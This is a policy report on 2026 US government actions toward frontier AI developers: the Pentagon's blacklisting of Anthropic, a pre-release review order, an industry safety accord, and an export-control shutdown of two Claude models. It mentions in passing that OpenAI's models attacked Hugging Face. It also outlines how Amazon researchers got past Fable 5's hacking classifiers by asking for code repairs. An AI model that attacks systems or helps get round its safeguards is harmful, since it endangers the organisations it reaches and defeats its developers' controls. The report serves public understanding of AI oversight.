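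The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who later took charge of designing the incident-reporting system. He described Claude as a black box controlled by a hostile party that might disable or alter it during a military operation. He also objected that Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions and had criticised the department in the press. The worry about reliability is reasonable, because a commander cannot inspect a model's weights for a hidden refusal, and a supplier that opposes a certain use could train its next model to refuse it.

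Anthropic replied that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before they approve it. If the department disliked the terms, it could buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Michael weakened his own case on March 4, the day after the designation, when he emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

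### Two courts, two answers

The two procurement laws led to cases in separate courts. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the designation under the older law. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a proper chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that the law did not authorize a ban on contractors' unrelated business. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban.

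Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms and not because of its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

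The wording of the laws may explain part of the difference. The older one concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which describes a foreign spy better than an American supplier in a contract dispute. The 2018 law refers to "any person". The appeals court still took a broad view of what such a person has to do to fall under the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats. The technology industry group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors are now less certain about what counts as a risk.

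That concern matters beyond this case. Developers often limit dangerous uses of their models, and governments sometimes encourage them to. If a government can treat a supplier as a security risk for refusing to remove a limit, companies that want government work have a reason to set fewer limits. The opposing concern is also serious, because a military that depends on a few companies cannot let each one decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The government could have addressed that concern by cancelling the contract, without declaring the company a threat.

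Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the 2018 designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

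### What each power can reach

The clearest gap in the American government's powers is that no law plainly lets an official stop a company from training a model on its own computers. Export controls could slow training indirectly, since a developer may need licences for foreign engineers who handle controlled weights. But this would do little to slow a company that could replace those engineers with Americans, and the effect would depend more on the nationality of the staff than on how dangerous the model is.

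| Aim | Most plausible power | How clear the power is |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a hosted model's release in the United States | Is-informed letter, if the company cannot separate foreign users from Americans | No clear power; the effect on Americans is indirect |
| Delay the publication of weights | Is-informed letter sent before publication | Doubtful, because export rules exempt published software |
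| Stop a company from sending closed weights abroad | Export controls | Fairly clear, though no listed control on weights is in force |
| Cut foreign access to a hosted model | IEEPA sanctions on named targets; is-informed letter for all foreigners | Sanctions are firmer; no court has ruled on the letter |
| Stop a training run | None; export controls or the Defense Production Act might delay one | No clear power |
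| Obtain information from a developer | Defense Production Act | Biden's 2023 order is a precedent, but no such reporting order is in force |
| Keep a model out of military systems | Supply-chain-risk designation | Upheld under the 2018 law, with a request for rehearing pending |
| Keep a foreign model out of American products | Rules on foreign technology | Plausible for commercial services; weak for downloaded weights |

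## What checks does the United States apply to new models?

American officials have no clear power to keep a new model from American customers, so they mostly ask companies to cooperate. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, the government invites developers to let it examine models with strong hacking skills before release. In the White House Accord, also from 2026, six companies promise to check their own models and hire outsiders to check them too.

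### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed the order on June 2, after calling off a signing in May. Section 3, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified set of cyber tests and a voluntary framework for reviewing models. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". This decision does not depend on a model's biological or chemical knowledge, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

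The framework has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
2. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

This lets defenders such as power companies and hospitals repair their software before criminals have the same tool. In July the White House launched the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, called GOLD EAGLE.

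Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to the other trusted partners. Many accounts, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe the period as a wait before public release. The Congressional Research Service gives the rule correctly but later refers more loosely to a review before public release. The order sets no minimum or maximum wait between the two releases, so a developer could release the model to the public on the day the partners receive it. Officials could also press the developer to keep the model among the partners for months, and the 30-day limit would not prevent this.

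During the review, the government may be the only outsider with access to a model that is also a powerful hacking tool. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it matters whether its staff are allowed to use the model for spying as well as testing. The order calls for rules on use, confidentiality and insider risks, but the government has not published them.

Officials first considered a 90-day review, according to a legal note on Mondaq, but settled on a shorter one. Under the order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause conceded little, because the president would have needed a new law from Congress or a broad reading of an existing one to impose such a system, according to Just Security. The order does create part of what a compulsory system would need. NYU Stern Center for Business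 and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government test for dangerous models is a stronger foundation than anything in President Biden's 2023 order.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case, although the government reviewed it before finishing the framework. OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and intended to launch the model openly on June 26. The government asked it to start with a small group of partners instead, and OpenAI identified the partners to officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" in a public post and said the company was working with the government toward a general release as fast as it could.

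The administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The model reached the public the next day, 13 days after the limited preview. It remains unclear how officials tested the model and what persuaded them to approve it.

All 13 days fell after the partners had received the model, a stage for which the order sets no time limit. If officials had wanted to keep GPT-5.6 at that stage until September, OpenAI could not have used the order's timetable to object.

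Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that OpenAI called its government reviews unsustainable, but doesn't give a reason. Altman's post suggests that the delay was at least part of the reason. Developers have to plan launches around computing capacity, customers and rivals' releases, and in June they had no published rule on how long a review could last.

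OpenAI could have refused the government's request, but it also had a strong reason to accept. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic, which then took two models offline worldwide.

### Who runs the reviews

According to Curi's sources, the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October 2026, and the Commerce Department was managing the process. Anthropic's Mythos 5 became available again on June 26, but only to organisations that the government had approved, and Anthropic promised to work with officials on release standards. Little is public about the reviews of OpenAI's and Google's models, though Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch.

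Commerce has a larger role than the order suggests. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the framework and required them only to consult Commerce. The NSA director still decides which models are covered. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, handles at least part of the selection of partners.

Companies send the government confidential lists of customers, and the government tells each company which customers it has cleared for early access to new models. The evidence is a list of documents that the government refused to release, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The list includes 28 messages about these clearances, dated between June 25 and September 17. The first came five weeks before officials finished the review framework,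 so they were approving individual customers before they had settled the rules.

Sean Cairncross has since left the post, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became acting national cyber director in November (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*).

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but would not describe its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official implied that the document was unclassified but said the White House did not have to "broadcast" it to everyone.

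Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Two weeks later the government sent it 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found for a narrower request.

One of them is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited the exemption for classified information, among other grounds. Either officials classified the framework after August or the earlier remark was misleading.

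Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact cyber tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and companies have a commercial interest in keeping their customer lists private. But neither is a reason to withhold how long a review lasts, who may become a trusted partner or how a company can challenge a decision. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework in September. In their letter, the groups accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026).

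A bank that is refused early access cannot tell whether it failed a security check or officials preferred a competitor. Independent software developers, many of whom maintain code that large companies rely on, have no visible way to apply for access. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) adds that outside researchers cannot find out whether the review covers the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. These are a litigant's arguments, but they follow from the lack of published rules.

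American allies also have reason to want the framework's text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could interfere with UK AISI's pre-release tests of American models, which have produced some of the best public evidence about what those models can do.

At present the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the responsible agencies can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes that would leave the tests classified. First, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Second, NIST would publish the qualifications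 for trusted partners. Publishing the qualifications would not delay a review, but adding an assessor would, and the whole review may last only 30 days.

### The limit on CAISI's reports

Citing national security, Cairncross told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026). CAISI continued testing, but outsiders lost a source of information about these models. The exact terms of the instruction are uncertain because it became public through unnamed people familiar with it (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

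CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre was no longer publishing its research. Later that month CAISI released draft guidance on uplift studies, which explains how to run a test but doesn't report how any particular model performed. The limit may have applied mainly to American models, or it may not have taken full effect for some weeks.

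A detailed report could help attackers by showing them which model hacks best and which safeguards are weakest. This is a good reason to leave out some details but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because UK AISI has described how far Mythos Preview got through a simulated attack without explaining how to carry one out.

Without the reports, the public has to rely more on what developers choose to reveal about their own products. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 showed how useful an independent check on a developer's claims can be. A hospital choosing between American models would want the same kind of check. ABC News notes that government researchers crash-test cars and publish the results.

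Miller suggests that developers are also worse off, because a company that spends heavily on safety gains less from a good government result if customers never see it. That could weaken one of the few commercial reasons for volunteering a model for testing.

The centre's independence has also become harder to judge. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften awkward findings, while others hope that a closer connection to the president will bring the centre more money and influence, and both could happen. If the centre published its results, outsiders could at least compare them with British ones and notice when something looked wrong.

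### The White House Accord

The order deals with hacking skills shortly before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of a model's life and more kinds of danger. President Trump signed the two-page document on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

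- Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
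- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from these teams and auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The wording about hacking is a response to that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The commitment on training could also help because government testing often misses models that a company is still developing or using only internally.

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the companies agreed to one with the White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

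| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have its independent board committee meet and check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

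The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on December 31 and meet the hiring deadline even if the first audit took two years. The auditor might also have little to check at first, because the company's minimum standards are not due until a month later. Because these standards are internal, the six companies could each adopt different ones, although they have agreed to meet regularly to develop common minimums.

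Companies also pay auditors to examine their financial accounts, but those auditors follow shared rules and answer to regulators, and the accord provides for neither. It creates no legal requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

The deadlines make some failures easier to spot. Anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has announced its roadmap. It will be harder to tell whether its new safety team has the authority to delay a launch, or whether the board committee received any unwelcome information. The accord also binds only its signatories, and Microsoft, which attended an August meeting on the government's review framework, has not signed it.

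### Can voluntary review work?

The NSA has tried something similar before. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, and the agency feared that foreign governments would use them to hide their messages. The American Council on Education set up a study group to discuss the problem with the agency. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the researchers could refuse.

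Some researchers took part in the scheme and others ignored it, and knowledge of strong encryption spread anyway. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. John Gilmore, a privacy activist, obtained a copy and posted it online. The government kept trying to contain encryption through export controls until 2000, when it largely relaxed them.

Voluntary review should be easier for frontier models than it was for encryption papers, because only a few companies can build the models, whereas anyone who knew the right mathematics could write a paper. A company can also withdraw a hosted model, which was impossible with Merkle's paper once it was online. Open-weight models are much more like the paper, and the current American framework leaves them out.

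The record so far is mildly encouraging. The three leading American developers have all taken part, and GPT-5.6 reached the public less than two weeks after its limited preview. Developers also benefit because government testers can draw on classified knowledge of real attackers, and a company that has been through a review is in a better position if something later goes wrong.

It is unclear, though, how voluntary this cooperation is. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the system effectively a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited preview. The legal note on Mondaq is more cautious, but also warns that refusing to cooperate could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation.

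If these critics are right, the reviews depend on officials' willingness to repeat what they did to Anthropic in June. No court has ruled on whether export law allowed that action. A ruling against the government could weaken the reviews even if Executive Order 14409 stayed the same, because developers would have less to fear from refusing a review.

Even if every developer cooperates, the review could miss important dangers. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials may define covered models too narrowly or have too little time to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding. Companies give the government sensitive details of their models, which makes the systems that store those details a target for foreign spies.

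Officials could fix some of this without new powers. They could publish a time limit for the whole process, including the time a model spends with trusted partners, and explain to the developer any delay they request. These steps would address much of what probably troubled OpenAI and make favouritism easier to detect.

But better rules would not settle what happens when a company refuses a review. If refusal has no consequences, the developer with the most to hide can skip the review. If it does, the review is compulsory in practice, but companies don't get the public criteria and right of appeal they would normally expect from a law.

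## What happened when the US government restricted two Claude models in June 2026?

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to cut off a commercial model already in wide public use. The government withdrew the controls after 18 days.

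### Distrust before the launch

Officials and Anthropic had already fallen out over who could use an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Since April, Anthropic had limited it to selected defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing, which began with 12 American technology and financial firms and soon took in about 40 more software companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that when the programme expanded abroad, the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

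Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the White House's claim that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over a customer with Chinese ties. But a source close to Anthropic said the company had removed the customer, a global telecoms firm, without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, some officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before anyone had reported a jailbreak of Fable 5.

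Anthropic released one new model in two forms on June 9, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. The company set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so a jailbreak that got slightly past them would probably reach only harmless material.

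According to Anthropic's June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic had warned at launch that someone probably would eventually.

### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

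Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 within days of the launch. Its researchers found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks.

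Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Nolan reports that a source gave Politico a slightly different version, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

On Friday officials told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He argued that the technique was narrow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

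The order covered only foreign nationals, but it applied to them everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not her nationality. If Anthropic had blocked only foreign addresses, a French engineer in Chicago could still have used the models, and the company would have been in breach of the order.

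Anthropic could perhaps have kept a few American customers online by having them vouch for their staff, but that would have taken time, and many large firms employ foreigners. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did put pressure on the government, because American customers lost access too, but the terms of the order are enough to explain why Anthropic cut off everyone.

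The government could have issued a narrower order that named only China, but that might have added little to Anthropic's own ban. The company already prohibits access from within China, so officials who feared Chinese spies were presumably worried about people who would hide their location.

### What the letter explained, and what it left out

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A Bloomberg report published in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says he gave no basis for the restrictions. The two reports are compatible, because Lutnick named a danger but offered no technical findings to show that these models posed it.

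Anthropic had to work out from conversations that the jailbreak was the problem. By the time it switched the models off, the government had given it only verbal evidence, though Anthropic had also seen a report that it believed was behind the order. Engineers need to know which requests produce which dangerous answers before they can repair a safeguard. The letter didn't include those details, so it was of little help to Anthropic, which officials wanted to act within hours.

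Officials gave other reasons in public. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. But an unnamed official said on June 12 that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

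What it would take to end the restriction depends on which of these reasons mattered. If it was the jailbreak, Anthropic could fix it. If the government's own defences were too weak, Anthropic had to wait for the government to strengthen them. If the concern was that foreign spies might use an unusually capable model, it was unclear what would be enough to lift the restriction.

The jailbreak also does little to explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, because that model had fewer safeguards to get past and only selected partners could use it. The earlier dispute over Glasswing's foreign members is a more likely reason, although the government has not confirmed this.

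### How serious was the jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave several Claude models code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that blocking it would make the model worse at fixing software.

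Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. On this evidence, the marginal risk was close to zero, because a foreign intelligence service that lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from a model outside the reach of American export controls.

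Most of this evidence comes from one side. Anthropic had a great deal to gain from showing that the jailbreak was trivial, and it chose Moussouris to review the paper. Her account deserves weight because she has a long record in the field and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but it is one person's reading. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the controls to end, though according to Moussouris they had not read the paper.

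The administration's account is much more alarming. Officials told FOX Business that Amazon had achieved a jailbreak, and the outlet reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). If so, Anthropic's tests on weaker models did not address the main concern. But neither the officials nor Amazon has published a demonstration, and Amazon does not discuss its security conversations with governments.

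A senior White House official also claimed that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment news site. Even if this is true, "verified" could mean only that the NSA repeated the technique and it worked. Anthropic did not dispute that the technique worked. To justify the order, the NSA would also have needed to show that Fable 5 gave an attacker something that other models did not.

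The most serious allegation is that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor reported that the government suspected this, but Semafor could not establish why. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. If officials had good evidence of such access, it was strange not to tell the company, because Anthropic stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks of this kind.

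### Two accounts of the same Friday

Anthropic's account comes from its two public statements, supplemented by people close to the company. The administration's account comes from Lutnick's letters, Sacks's posts and unnamed officials.

| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Was the launch responsible? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release |
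| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours asking it to cooperate | It had 90 minutes to withdraw the model, and the first call gave no details |
| Did it refuse to act? | Yes, Amodei would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw Fable 5 | No, it disputed the danger but never refused to fix a problem |
| Could officials reach Amodei? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

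Both accounts may be partly true. A company that insists a problem is minor can sound to an official as if it is refusing to help. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially took the position that "this is not a real issue". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report in which a senior official described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". Even on that account, the government imposed a worldwide licence requirement less than a day after first contact.

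The dispute over whether the government approved the release matters more than the one about the retreat. If the government tested Fable 5 and cleared it, officials already knew that its safeguards were imperfect, because no developer's safeguards are perfect. They could still have changed their minds when they saw Amazon's paper, but they would need to explain what was new in it. FOX Business reports that the government had told Anthropic this launch would be the first test case for the June executive order. Officials may therefore have expected the company to give way on any concern they raised, well founded or not.

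### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. They met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can offer.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Organisations named in an annex to his letter could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees, so they no longer had to separate staff by nationality. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had weaker safeguards. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model.

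Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's paper more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws, so the change may have done little to hinder attackers. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

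Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

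If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these questions, which is the most directly relevant to whether to restrict a model. The technique also took some manual work to use, though the publicity made it much easier to find.

The government did not say which of these changes persuaded it to lift the order. Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its view supports lifting the order but makes Lutnick's reasons for issuing it harder to understand.

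### Who checked the evidence?

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He told Representative Pramila Jayapal that it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). When she asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment is the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

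It is unclear from Kessler's answer what CAISI had assessed by the afternoon of June 12. CAISI had a testing partnership with Anthropic, so it may well have known how good the underlying model was at hacking. But the letter came roughly a day after Jassy's call to Bessent. In that time CAISI could have repeated Amazon's technique and perhaps tried it on a few other models, though it would have had little time to study how a foreign military might use the results.

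Kessler also confirmed that the order had no interagency review, and said that it did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said "is-informed" letters do not necessarily go through that review. He was describing the bureau's usual practice, which does not settle whether the law required more in this case. The practice makes sense when an official learns that machine parts are about to be shipped to a weapons factory and can't wait for three departments to agree.

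It is a worse fit for a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Several senior officials took part on June 12, including Bessent, Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, so Commerce did not act alone. But talking to Amodei on the phone is different from reviewing evidence. An interagency review might have required someone to write down what Fable 5 could do that other models could not, and another department could then have challenged that claim.

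Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers now know his bureau can restrict who gets their models if they ignore the process in the June executive order. He thus presented the action against Anthropic partly as a warning to other developers, although the order describes that process as voluntary.

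### What the 18 days cost

Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days when it became unavailable, so few could have come to depend on it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. They could go back to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not restrict. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks but presumably still had Mythos Preview. Defenders lost some ability to find and repair flaws, but much less than if the government had restricted every Claude model.

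The damage to trust was probably greater. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that those who control other countries' infrastructure can unplug it. At the time, the Trump administration was running a programme to promote American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said its willingness to remove the best models from all foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision-makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

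Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government. Amazon told Anthropic about its finding and then told the government, and a worldwide shutdown followed a day later. The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell officials. Because US reviews depend on voluntary disclosure, even slightly more reluctance could mean that officials lose more information than they gained in June.

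Some costs continued after the controls ended. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way while their adversaries carry on.

### Emergency, overreaction or retaliation?

The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. Because Anthropic hosts both models, the government could reverse the order once it knew more, as it later did.

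But hosting also made waiting less risky. Anthropic was monitoring Fable 5 for misuse and could have switched it off at any time, so officials could have spent the weekend testing Amazon's technique on other models. A determined attacker can do real harm in a weekend, and if officials had evidence that a Chinese group was already using the jailbreak, they had good reason not to wait. Without such evidence, the emergency argument might justify a pause of a few days, but it does not easily justify one of 18 days.

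Critics say the government overreacted to a claim that nobody had properly checked. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that the government imposed the compulsory clearance that its own executive order had just ruled out, and did so with less process. Rasser objects that a private company's unvalidated claim decided a public question. The public evidence on the jailbreak mostly supports the critics. Officials reply that they did validate the claim, and some of their evidence may be classified.

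Others suspect retaliation. In CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order. The company was still fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. Some of the officials' complaints also had little to do with security. They objected that Anthropic had enlisted an expert they considered a "radical Democrat", and one source told Axios that a change of attitude might be enough to resolve the dispute.

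Sacks and a White House official denied any link with the Pentagon dispute, and other facts support their denial. The same administration had approved 111 Glasswing customers, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. Two weeks after the letter, it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. An administration official said officials had singled out Anthropic in June because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. That reason is coherent, although it applies to the model's abilities and not to the jailbreak.

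The most likely explanation seems to be that officials overreacted, and that distrust built up over Glasswing made the overreaction worse. Restrictions meant to punish Anthropic would probably have lasted longer. Still, officials who already disliked the company may have been quicker to believe the worst about its model, and that bias would be hard to find in documents.

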